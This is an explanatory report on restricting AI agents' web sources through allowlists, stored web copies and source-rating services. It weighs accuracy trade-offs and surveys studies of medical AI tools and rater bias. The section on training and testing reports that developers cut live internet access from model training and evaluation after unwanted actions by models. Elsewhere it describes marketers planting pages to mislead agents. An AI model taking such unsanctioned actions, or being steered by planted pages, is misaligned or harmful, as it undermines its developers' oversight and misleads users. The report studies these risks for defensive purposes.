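In Code, putting a host on the allowlist lets the agent fetch from it without asking the user for permission, but leaving a host off doesn't block it. New Code sessions start in an automatic mode that fetches from unlisted hosts without asking. An administrator who wants to prevent this can require approval for every fetch or remove the fetch tool.

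Anthropic also approves sources in this mode. Before Code fetches a page, it checks with Anthropic's servers whether the domain is on the company's blocklist, and it doesn't fetch the page if it gets no reply. An administrator can switch the check off, for example to avoid sending Anthropic the names of the sites staff's agents visit.

Exempting search from the allowlist makes sense if the purpose is to control where the organisation's computers connect. A search on the cloud company's servers opens no connection from the user's machine to the promotional site, so no data can leak to it directly. The exemption becomes a problem when an organisation assumes the allowlist also controls what evidence the agent receives. To control that, the county would have to turn search off or connect a search server that filters its own results.

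### A stored copy works like a second list

OpenAI's offline search for ChatGPT workspaces is in effect an allowlist of pages. Whether a page is included depends largely on technical factors, such as whether the site allows crawlers or relies heavily on scripts, and not on whether anyone has judged the page accurate.

The copy also leaves out some of what a reader would need to judge a page. A result may not show when OpenAI copied the page, and the company advises against using offline search to prove what a page said at a particular time. Coverage of niche sites may be incomplete, and a link may lead to a page that isn't in the copy. Users may see no indication that they are searching stored pages.

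Amazon has a separate search service for models on Bedrock, its platform for hosting AI models, with a setting that turns live web access on or off. The setting is on by default but works only if an administrator has granted permission. When it is off, the search uses only Amazon's own index and no request data leaves the company's systems, according to AWS's *Launching External Web Access for Web Search on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). An administrator can also write a permission rule that denies web search to an entire organisation, as a sample policy from AWS shows, and the model plays no part in setting such rules.

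When an organisation uses a stored copy and an allowlist together, an agent can read only the pages that are in the copy and on the list. If the certification body blocks crawlers, the database will be missing from the copy, and the county can't make it available by adding it to the list. The remaining sources may be worse than the missing one, and how much ability the agent loses as a result needs to be measured.

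### What a domain name leaves open

Software can check a domain without reading the page, so a list of allowed domains is easy to enforce. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) describes a setup in which all traffic from an agent's browser passes through a firewall. The firewall reads the destination's name in the opening message of each encrypted connection and forwards the traffic if the name matches the list. Encryption hides the rest of the address, so the firewall can't distinguish between pages on the same site.

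Allowing a domain allows every page on it, though the pages may not be equally good. In one AWS example, a pharmaceutical company restricts its agent to the sites of two American health agencies and to ClinicalTrials.gov, which AWS counts as an approved regulatory source. ClinicalTrials.gov is a government database, but the companies and researchers who run the trials write the entries. In another example, a legal team restricts its agent to sec.gov, the site of the American financial regulator, because it trusts only that primary source. The regulator also publishes letters there from members of the public who object to its proposed rules, and the allowlist permits the agent to read them.

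The domain can even make such a text more persuasive. Schuster, Gautam and Markert found that many models favour government sources, so a model may give more weight to a stranger's letter when it appears under a regulator's government address. None of the tests so far has examined this case, though swapping web addresses did change which products agents chose.

Sites that host other people's pages are even harder to handle. A wildcard entry in Anthropic's list, such as *.example.com, admits every subdomain of example.com. On a blogging platform that gives each customer a subdomain, one entry would admit every customer, including the marketer. Blocking the platform would exclude them all, perhaps including the only engineer who has taken a Brand X filter apart. A blocklist can also miss claims that move to other sites, as the Pravda network's did when Wikipedia's references linked to it.

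Domains also change hands. If the residents' forum closes and its registration lapses, the marketer can buy the name and publish whatever he likes there. The allowlist entry remains valid because the name is the same. A filter for recent pages would make things worse, since it would remove the residents' old posts and keep the marketer's new ones.

The opposite error, blocking a good source, is more ordinary. Suppose the certification body moves to a new domain and redirects the old one automatically. Human visitors hardly notice, but an application that checks redirects against its list, as Claude Desktop does in Chat and Cowork, won't follow it. The agent loses its best source until somebody updates the list. An administrator who records when and why she approved each site at least has something to check against later. Such a record is just as useful for a ready-made list, whose compilers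 may have had reasons that the county doesn't share.

The search provider's ranking further narrows what the agent reads from the permitted sites. Suppose 40 pages on the county's three permitted sites match a query and the search returns ten. The ranking has then excluded 30 pages that the county approved. If eight of the ten come from the forum, the agent will mostly read residents' opinions, although the administrator gave the certification database the same status. Filtering by the allowlist also moves the remaining pages up, so a forum post that would have ranked sixtieth on the open web may rank first once the search has removed everything above it.

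The agent can narrow its search to the certification database first, then to the government site, and turn to the forum only if neither has an answer. An allowlist cannot set this order because it treats all its entries alike. The order has to come from the agent's instructions or from the program that sends its searches.

### Training and testing on a stored web

In October 2026, two leading developers also restricted what their models can reach before release, in response to unwanted actions by models. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic ended live internet access in all its internal evaluations on 9 October. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced its move to a cached web for training its most advanced models.

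The new containment measures cover evaluation as well as training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Constantin reports that OpenAI based the decision on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and plans to keep the rule until it has better safeguards. Some outside connections remain so that tests can run and staff can watch them.

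The change was meant to limit what models can do, but it also affects what they learn from. On the live web, a model in training could open a page that nobody at the company had considered. Now it can open only pages in the copy, so the developer decides which web pages the model practises on, at least through the rules it uses to build the copy.

Outsiders have some information about how OpenAI chooses pages, but most of it concerns related cases. OpenAI's summary of its training text lists only types of site. Its guidance on why pages are missing from offline search covers only ChatGPT, so the copy used in training may follow different rules. Constantin's account of the October change gives the security reasons but no criteria for selecting pages.

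The criteria matter because a model learns habits of reading during training. Suppose the training copy has the same gaps as the one in ChatGPT. It would include the marketer, who allows crawlers, but not a certification body that blocks them. After practising on thousands of such questions, a model might learn that certificates aren't worth looking for and that a confident review is usually the best evidence available. It could then keep this habit when working for a county office whose allowlist does include the database.

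A developer could also use this control to teach the model better habits, by planting false pages whose errors the developer knows, keeping the certificates in the copy, and rewarding the model for finding the errors. The developer can't control the live web this way, because a page can change between attempts and nobody may know which of two conflicting pages is right. So the effect of a stored web on an agent's judgment depends on what the developer puts in it and how the developer scores the answers.

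A fixed copy of the web lets a developer evaluate two models with the same question and exactly the same pages, so any difference in their scores can't come from a change in the web. However, the copy contains nothing written after the developer made it. If a marketer later studies a new model and writes a page to mislead it, the evaluation can't test the model against that kind of page unless the developer thought of something similar first.

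The customer's settings don't fill this gap, because they apply only after release. An agent can practise on one selection of the web, be tested on another and then work on the live internet or a customer's short list, with a different approver each time. A county that wants to know whether its agent has ever practised reading a certification database would have to ask the developer.

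## How much capability does an agent lose when its sources are restricted?

Suppose the county limits its agent to the government site and the certification database. The agent could lose four things:

- coverage, because neither site deals with some of the questions that staff ask;
- freshness, because a newer page elsewhere may correct the old government page;
- the ability to check one source against another, because often only one of the two sites has an answer;
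- chance findings, such as a plumber's blog post about Brand X cartridges that crack in cold weather, which the agent comes across while looking for something else.

Coverage is the easiest to measure, since someone can count the questions the approved pages answer. Stale pages and missing checks show up as wrong answers to questions the approved pages do cover. The loss of chance findings hardly shows up in tests, because whoever writes a test question already knows the answer.

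### The break-even point

A restriction improves accuracy if it prevents more errors than it causes. Suppose an allowlist covers 70 of 100 questions, and the agent answers those with 95 per cent accuracy. It answers the other 30 from its training and gets half of them right, for a total score of 66.5 + 15 = 81.5. With open web access, the agent finds sources for 95 questions and answers the other five from its training, with the same 50 per cent accuracy. To match the restricted score, it must get 79 of the 95 right, or about 83 per cent.

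More generally, let L be the share of questions that the list covers and W the share that the open web covers. Let *a* be the agent's accuracy on the questions the list covers and *m* its accuracy from memory. Open access wins if the agent's accuracy on what it looks up is higher than

m + (L / W) × (a − m)

In the example, this is 0.50 + (70/95) × 0.45 = 0.83. The threshold moves with the length of the list and the quality of the model's memory:

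| Questions the list covers | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy that open access needs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 74% |
| 70 of 100 | 50% | 83% |
| 90 of 100 | 50% | 93% |
| 70 of 100 | 20% | 75% |
| 70 of 100 | 80% | 91% |

A model with a good memory makes a list harder to beat, because it loses less when the list has no answer.

Whether open access clears the 83 per cent threshold depends on how often the agent meets false pages. Suppose it is right 95 per cent of the time when its search results are clean, but only 20 per cent when a false page ranks first. Its average accuracy stays above the threshold as long as false pages rank first in fewer than about 16 per cent of its searches. An over-cautious agent that rejects sound pages can tolerate fewer false ones.

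If the agent answers every question and every error carries the same penalty, the size of that penalty doesn't change the break-even point between open access and the list, because the option with more right answers also has fewer wrong ones. The penalty matters once the agent can decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and declining scores 0. Answering is worthwhile only if the agent is right more often than k/(1 + k). When that figure is higher than the agent's accuracy from memory, the agent should decline the questions it can't look up, and k/(1 + k) replaces *m* in the formula. Open access then needs 91 per cent accuracy to beat the list of 70 if an error loses 4 points, and 94 per cent if it loses 9.

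Some errors may do more harm than others. A model guessing from memory could name any filter, whereas a marketer's page steers every reader to the same bad one. If wrong answers from the open web do twice as much harm as other wrong answers, and the agent answers every question, open access needs 92 per cent accuracy.

An agent could also search the approved sources first and use the open web only when they have no answer. It would still get 66.5 of the first 70 questions right, and would score higher than with the approved sources alone if it were right more than half the time on the 25 questions that only the web covers. If it were right on 80 per cent of those, it would score 89. However, the agent has to recognise when the approved sources have no answer.

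### How much a fixed collection covers

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of documents to allow fair comparisons between agents. A model looked for pages that supported each answer, and people checked the evidence, which left 830 questions. The researchers then added distracting pages from Google searches, bringing the collection to 100,195 documents.

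GPT-5 answered 55.9 per cent of the questions correctly with a traditional keyword search and 70.1 per cent with a newer method that matches texts by meaning. Both methods searched the same pages, so the choice of search software alone can lower an agent's accuracy by 14 points. But the test can't measure the effect of missing sources, because the researchers built the collection around the answers, whereas an approver has to choose sources before knowing the questions.

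A later test by an overlapping team comes closer to that situation. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same 830 answers in ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that Nvidia assembled for training language models. They could fully support only 80 of the questions, and 43 of those only after editing the question or answer. Even a collection this large can therefore lack a page needed to answer a question. The count understates ClimbMix's coverage, because the researchers required evidence for every clue in a question and their keyword search may have missed relevant pages. BrowseComp questions are also deliberately obscure.

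Restricting an agent to Wikipedia is like giving it an allowlist with one entry. *CORE* (2026) uses 232 BrowseComp questions that people verified against Wikipedia, or 18 per cent of the original 1,266. Wikipedia appears to do better than the far larger ClimbMix, probably because the *CMASS* checks were stricter.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also measured how well models answer questions without sources. They edited questions from four benchmarks to fit the ClimbMix corpus, then had each model answer them once from memory and once with search.

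| Type of question | GPT-6.1 Sol, memory | GPT-6.1 Sol, search | Qwen 3.5 9B, memory | Qwen 3.5 9B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (BrowseComp-Plus) | 52.5% | 85.0% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Complete lists (DeepSearchQA) | 70.4% | 90.1% | 12.7% | 39.4% |
| Mostly totals and other aggregates (Total Recall QA) | 86.8% | 94.1% | 39.7% | 57.4% |
| Facts that link Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA) | 89.7% | 94.6% | 27.5% | 70.1% |

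Without any sources, GPT-6.1 Sol, a strong OpenAI model, loses only 5 points on HotpotQA but 32.5 points on obscure facts. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, loses 43 points on HotpotQA. An organisation that uses a cheaper model therefore depends more on the quality of its list of approved sources.

An agent may also fail to find the right page even when its sources include it. GPT-6.1 Sol got 34 questions wrong with search, but answered 32 of them correctly when the researchers put the supporting documents into its input.

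None of these scores measures what an agent would lose by moving from the live web to a fixed collection, because the researchers dropped or edited the questions that their collections couldn't support. A restricted agent would do worst on those questions.

### An archive and the open web on the same questions

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. The University of Iceland runs a public information service about the European Union, and in 2026 it prepared an AI version before a referendum on resuming membership talks. In the study, Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from the service's archive and once from web search. The archive held about 670 relevant articles, written by experts and approved by editors. Five paid students with a background in European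 affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

| Reviewers' judgment | Archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, where it answers the question | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, where it answers the question | 87% | 72% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, so the main loss was coverage. Of the archive answers that failed to address the question, 87 per cent carried a notice that the material was insufficient. Reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35 per cent of web answers. Yet most web answers were accurate, which suggests that a weak source often causes no visible factual errors.

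At these rates, the archive would produce about 43 accurate and 5 inaccurate answers per 100 questions, and the web about 78 and 14. The web is therefore the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right one does good. If the two sources are in fact equally accurate when they give an answer, the web is still better whenever the service is accurate enough to be worth running.

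The study doesn't separate the effect of the archive's coverage from the effect of its age, because nobody had updated the archive since 2013. Age can't explain all of the archive's failures, though, since it also failed to answer 55 per cent of the questions about historical context. The reviewers could see which answers came from the web, and a language model had written the questions. Iceland's foreign ministry funded the service but had no role in the evaluation.

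### Medical assistants with curated literature

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from medical literature. A review titled *OpenEvidence* reports the founder's claim that the company trained the tool only on sources it may legally use. At first these were free materials from American health agencies, and they later included licensed journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The collection is much narrower than the web, but it may include articles that an open search finds only behind a paywall.

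Two studies in June 2026 compared OpenEvidence with general models and reached opposite conclusions. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, and compared its answers with those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all three with web search on. In the main analysis, doctors compared pairs of answers in their own specialty without knowing which system wrote them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won, by 21.1 points.

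OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the doctors, but the researchers had no affiliation with the company, and their statistician analyzed the results without knowing which system was which. Who took part is a bigger concern, because the company emailed 12,000 doctors and only 149 completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence also won among doctors who had no account with it, though by a smaller margin.

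In the other study, by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, the general models outperformed OpenEvidence. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, TechTarget reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini scored 90.2 to 97.4 per cent and OpenEvidence 89.6 per cent. On HealthBench, another medical benchmark, the general models scored 77 to 88 out of 100 and OpenEvidence 62.6. The general models also did better on 100 real clinical questions, for which 12 doctors judged the answers blind.

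Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, objecting that the general models may have been trained on the benchmark answers. The company also alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had asked to use its technology in a competing product and been refused. Oermann replied that they had disclosed their interests as the rules required. The objection about training does not apply to the 100 real questions, which two outside experts told Spichak were the most compelling part of the study.

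The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU team's real questions came from an organisation's internal ChatGPT, so each kind of tool won on questions doctors had chosen to ask that kind of tool. The grading matters too. OpenEvidence ranked fourth of five systems on HealthBench when AI models graded the answers, but first of four on Feng and colleagues' sample of HealthBench questions, where doctors compared the answers.

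A third study gives the curated tools some support. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 20 general models and four clinical tools on 100 real cases in which doctors had asked specialists for advice, plus 1,000 variants. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, which one would expect from a narrow collection. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that its own tool came first, ahead of OpenEvidence, Doximity and Glass Health, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four.

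Smaller tests from 2025 had mixed results. In *Battle of the Bots*, OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot ranked highest among 15 tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support*, ChatGPT-4o was two and a half times as likely as OpenEvidence to give a fully accurate answer about treatments for a heart valve, some of which regulators had only recently approved.

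A medical assistant that relies on curated literature can evidently compete with general models that search the web. But these studies compare whole products, which differ in their underlying models, instructions and layout as well as their sources. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's advantage to engineering and customisation in general. The same product might do better or worse with open search added.

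### An experiment that would isolate the restriction

A direct test would change only the pages. Researchers would save a large copy of the web on a single day, false pages included, and collect questions that staff had really asked. An approver who had not seen the questions would write the list. The same agent, with the same search software, would then answer every question with access to:

- the whole copy;
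- only the pages on the list;
- the listed pages as they stood a year earlier, to measure the value of freshness;
- the listed pages with only one source left for each claim, to measure the value of checking;
- an equally long list of the most visited sites, to show whether the approver's judgment adds anything;
- no pages at all.

Graders who didn't know which pages the agent had would count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, since the break-even point depends on all three. If exactly one of the two conditions gives the right answer on a fifth of the questions, a little over 600 questions would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy. Measuring the useful things an agent finds by chance would require an open-ended task. For example, the agent could write a briefing on water filters, and a specialist could mark anything useful that nobody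 had asked for.

### Which tasks lose most

A stored collection does worst on breaking events, because they happen after it was assembled, and the model's training data usually ends even earlier. If accuracy from memory falls to zero, the break-even point in the first example drops from 83 to 70 per cent. An agent restricted to a list of live news sites loses less, but it must wait for one of them to report the event. The open web is also least reliable during that wait, because the event is still a data void.

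Restricting an agent to a list of approved sources makes it worse on local facts, because such lists tend to reflect the places where their compilers work. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions. Answers for the United States matched management guidelines better than answers for Canada, Uruguay, Kenya, Taiwan and Oman. This finding is tentative because the clinicians made only 80 evaluations and were also the study's authors. Local evidence may also be in a video of a council meeting or a scanned report, which a list of text outlets would exclude. Of the 423 difficult questions in *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), which covers 13 languages, 39 per cent involved video and 30 per cent involved PDFs, books or scans.

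Restricting an agent's sources probably also badly limits its ability to fix rare software faults. If a fault appears when two particular versions run together, the only account of it may be a stranger's forum post, which no approver would have thought to list. The agent can often detect a wrong post easily by trying the fix in a sandbox and checking whether the fault disappears. The poor coverage of approved sources and the ease of catching errors both favour open access, provided the agent doesn't run a stranger's code where it could do damage.

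Restricting sources can also undermine a request for a complete list, since one missing source can make the whole answer wrong. If the county asks for every filter that a manufacturer has recalled, an agent that finds only nine of the ten has failed, and a household may keep using the tenth.

Restricting an agent's sources reduces its capability least when the model already knows the answer or one institution keeps the authoritative record. For instance, the agent needs almost nothing beyond the certification database to find out which filters have a lead certificate. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical centre, divides his work similarly. He told Spichak he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose, but takes a difficult case to a general model for a second opinion.

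## What biases do gatekeepers introduce?

A county administrator can choose three sites for questions about water filters in an afternoon. If staff also ask about measles, zoning and last night's storm, she needs hundreds of sites, and she will probably borrow somebody else's ratings, along with the raters' biases. A bias here means a consistent error in one direction, such as repeatedly omitting sound sources from one region or one side of politics. An agent can't correct it by reading more pages from the same list, and whoever selects the evidence can steer the agent's conclusions even if it reasons perfectly. Publishers, AI companies and states also shape what an agent reads, often for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

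### Wikipedia's list of disputed sources

Volunteers on the English Wikipedia have kept a public list of "perennial sources" since 2018. The name refers to sources that editors argue about again and again. The list has five categories:

- generally reliable, such as the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Guardian* and Al Jazeera;
- marginally reliable, where editors disagree or the answer depends on the circumstances, such as *National Review* and Salon;
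- generally unreliable, such as the Daily Wire and Daily Kos;
- deprecated, which means that editors generally prohibit the source, such as the *Daily Mail*, Newsmax and Occupy Democrats;
- blacklisted, mostly for persistent spamming of links, such as Natural News.

Wikipedia editors debate how well a source meets the site's guideline on a public noticeboard, and the list records any consensus with links to the discussion. In 2024, about 120 editors spent two months discussing the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. They judged it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but generally reliable on hate groups and extremism in the United States. More than 40 Jewish organisations objected to the decision.

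Such entries are more precise than a list of domains can be. The entry for CNET, a technology site, has separate ratings for three periods, because the site's standards fell after a change of owner and fell further when it began publishing AI-written articles. Software that checks only the domain would have to apply one rating to all three periods.

Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* page says that its list is neither a set of pre-approved sources nor a set of banned ones, and that a source's absence implies nothing about its reliability, only that nobody has seriously questioned it yet. A county that copied the "generally reliable" entries into an allowlist would therefore admit many newspapers that people have argued over and exclude the certification database, perhaps because the database is so plainly sound that no editor ever needed to discuss it.

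The editors are volunteers, so the verdicts depend on who takes part. When they banned most uses of the *Daily Mail* in 2017, an editorial in *The Times* suggested that they disliked the *Mail*'s opinions more than its errors. Defenders of the list can point to the public archive, where anyone can read the arguments and reopen them. They can also point out that the lower categories include partisan sites from both left and right, but this is weak evidence of fairness, since a fair list need not reject equal numbers from each side.

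### How a score can reward fame and punish location

Rating bodies cover far more sites than Wikipedia's editors do. NewsGuard scores news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* describes these criteria and treats sites that score below 60 as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates more than 9,000 outlets and other organisations, and researchers widely use its ratings.

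Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, examined how MBFC arrives at its scores. Its credibility rating adds up points for factual reporting (0 to 4), lack of political bias (0 to 3), and traffic and age (0 to 3), then subtracts up to 2 if the outlet's country lacks press freedom. A total of 6 or more means high credibility. Three invented outlets show how the published rules work:

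| | Old, popular outlet | New outlet with few readers | The same new outlet in a country rated "total oppression" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual reporting | Mixed: 1 | High: 3 | High: 3 |
| Political bias | Left-center: 2 | Least biased: 3 | Least biased: 3 |
| Traffic and age | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Press freedom | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Credibility | 6 (high) | 6 (high) | 4 (medium) |

In the first column, an outlet makes up for mixed accuracy with a large readership and many years in business. In the third, an accurate outlet loses its high rating because of where it publishes. Penalizing location makes some sense, since a censored press can't report everything, but the penalty is the same for a state broadcaster and an independent paper that defies the censor.

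On a scale from 0 to 4, Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) gives NATO countries an average freedom score of 3.1 and other countries 2.0. Of 13 countries with which the United States has strained or hostile relations, 12 get the lowest rating. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues see this as one sign that MBFC quantifies the common sense of a ruling class. The scores alone are not enough to establish this, because many of those 13 governments jail journalists, which could also explain their low ratings.

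The Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) bias score is harder to defend as a measure of credibility. It runs from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). An outlet's economic and social positions account for 70 per cent of the score, and balance in news and editorials accounts for the other 30 per cent. A socialist newspaper at −7.5 on both positions would score −5.25 overall even if its coverage were perfectly balanced. MBFC would label it "left" and give it 1 credibility point instead of 3.

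Many researchers seem not to have looked closely at how Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) works. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues found it in 372 of the 10,642 papers they collected, often described as an "independent fact-checking organization". According to MBFC's own website, Dave Van Zandt, who is not a journalist, is the company's sole owner and operator and makes all final editorial decisions, and its method is "not a tested scientific method". Eight of the 32 most cited papers that mention MBFC develop ways to detect misinformation. If a developer trained a filter on MBFC's labels and applied it to training text, Van Zandt's judgments could affect what a model learns without appearing on any list.

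### Do raters agree because they are right?

A crude rubric can still give roughly correct scores, and one way to check is to compare raters who use different methods. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 domains. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The researchers conclude that experts generally agree on which sites are better than others.

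They rescaled every set to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Some of their examples show what agreement about rank leaves open:

| Outlet | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media | Eight fact-checkers | Lasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
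| Common Dreams | withheld | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

All five sets of ratings place the *New York Times* above Fox News and Fox News above Breitbart. But an allowlist needs a cut-off, and a cut-off of 0.60 would admit Fox News only under Ad Fontes Media's ratings. The fact-checkers' ratings would also exclude the *Chicago Tribune*, while MBFC's would comfortably admit Common Dreams, a progressive site that the fact-checkers put almost at the bottom. So the choice of rater and cut-off decides the cases people are most likely to dispute.

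The six sets are also not fully independent. One, the Iffy index, consists of sites that MBFC rated low in credibility. Another, by Lasser and colleagues, combines lists that media and fact-checking organisations compiled. Agreement between a set and the ratings or lists it was built from adds little evidence.

Even raters who never copied one another could share a bias, perhaps because they trained in the same newsrooms or hold similar politics. Suppose each score is the sum of an outlet's true quality Q, a bias B that all raters share and an error E that is particular to the rater, and that the three vary independently. The correlation between two raters is then

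(var Q + var B) / (var Q + var B + var E)

where "var" is the variance, a measure of how much something differs between outlets. With variances of 1 for quality, 1 for shared bias and 0.5 for individual error, the correlation is 2/2.5 = 0.80. With variances of 2, 0 and 0.5, it is also 0.80, although these raters share no bias at all. The correlation can't distinguish the two cases. Averaging many raters removes the individual errors, but in the first case even a perfect average would correlate with true quality at only about 0.71. Lin and colleagues, who built such an average themselves, concede that a bias common to all the sets would remain in it.

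One worry is that gatekeepers are politically biased against conservative outlets. *Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025) notes that right-leaning sites tend to score lower in NewsGuard's ratings, but cautions against attributing this to biased labelling because the database is so extensive and detailed. An extensive, detailed database can still be biased, but the lower scores don't prove that this one is, since its right-leaning sites may publish more falsehoods.

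To test whether a rater of news outlets is politically biased, somebody would have to draw claims at random from each outlet and have people check them without seeing who published them. The draw has to be random because fact-checkers normally choose claims that look suspicious to them. If left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with the same measured accuracy received different scores from the rater, the rater would be biased. Some researchers now have language models rate outlets instead, but a model may have learned the same opinions as human raters from its training text.

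### Outlets that nobody has rated

The raters agree about the sites they have rated, but much of the world's press remains unrated. NewsGuard began with American sites and has expanded mainly within Europe and the English-speaking world. Even within Wikipedia, one language edition's verdict on a source doesn't always apply in the others. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media, and in 2022 a European Union task force found editions in Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese citing pro-Russian sites that the English edition had blacklisted.

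Allowlists exclude unrated sites, while blocklists admit them, even when both use the same ratings. Suppose a careful newspaper in Nairobi has no score. An allowlist of sites scoring at least 60 excludes it along with the propaganda, so an agent learns too little about Kenya. A blocklist of sites scoring below 60 admits the newspaper, but also every unrated propaganda site in Kenya, so the agent may learn falsehoods.

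The Iffy index lists only unreliable sites, so Lin and colleagues gave every unlisted domain a perfect score of 1. One of these was whatdoesitmean.com, which MBFC scored 0.11 and both the fact-checkers and Lasser and colleagues scored 0. Raters can't review every site, so they sensibly add the most popular ones first. But this makes coverage weakest for less popular sites, which an agent's model probably also knows least about.

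### The American dispute over NewsGuard

Advertisers use reliability ratings to decide where not to advertise, so a low score can cost an outlet money. This has drawn NewsGuard into a legal fight with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer regulator. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, accused NewsGuard in November 2024 of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. He later said it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". In May 2025 the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's methods and communications going back to 2018.

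NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was retaliating against speech that the First Amendment protects. It says that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have attacked its ratings. The FTC responded that its inquiry concerned collusion in digital advertising and that NewsGuard had mischaracterised Ferguson's remarks (Foretek, 2026, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*).

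The FTC reached agreements with NewsGuard's potential customers. In September 2025 it approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, on a condition that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard. NewsGuard's complaint (2026) blames the condition on lobbying by Newsmax, a conservative media company unhappy with its low rating. Similar orders followed for Dentsu, WPP and Publicis in April 2026, and later for Havas. The FTC alleges that the six largest agencies colluded to impose common "brand safety" standards, and that this protected them from competition with each other and deprived disfavoured political viewpoints of advertising money.

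The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) bars the agency for ten years from directing advertising with inclusion or exclusion lists based on political viewpoints, which the order defines to include "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting". It also bars lists based on journalistic standards that a third party has set. Dentsu may still apply such a list if an advertiser expressly asks for it, but it may not offer one client's list to another.

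The day after it filed these settlements, the FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying it no longer needed them. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had widened the retaliation because they discouraged agencies from buying its ratings. A federal judge refused to temporarily block the FTC's measures, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. At the hearing on 6 October, NewsGuard's lawyer argued that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones", according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). The judges pressed him on what harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

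The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because unlawful collusion between agencies over ratings and bias by the rater can each occur without the other. No court has decided whether either occurred, since Dentsu settled without admitting wrongdoing and the NewsGuard case has so far focused on harm and free speech.

The orders cover advertising purchases, so the county may still use NewsGuard's scores to restrict its agent. But the orders could affect the scores indirectly, because a rater that loses customers after annoying a well-connected outlet has a reason to rate the next one more leniently. There is no evidence that NewsGuard has softened a rating, but an approver who relies on any rater should ask who pays it and who can punish it for a low score.

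### Gatekeepers who aren't judging accuracy

*Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes how AI companies change what people read through routine decisions that outsiders can't see. These decisions determine which sources a system retrieves, which reference works stay up to date, and which datasets a company buys. Paywalls, limits on crawlers and commercial deals also contribute to the skew, which can arise without anyone intending to mislead.

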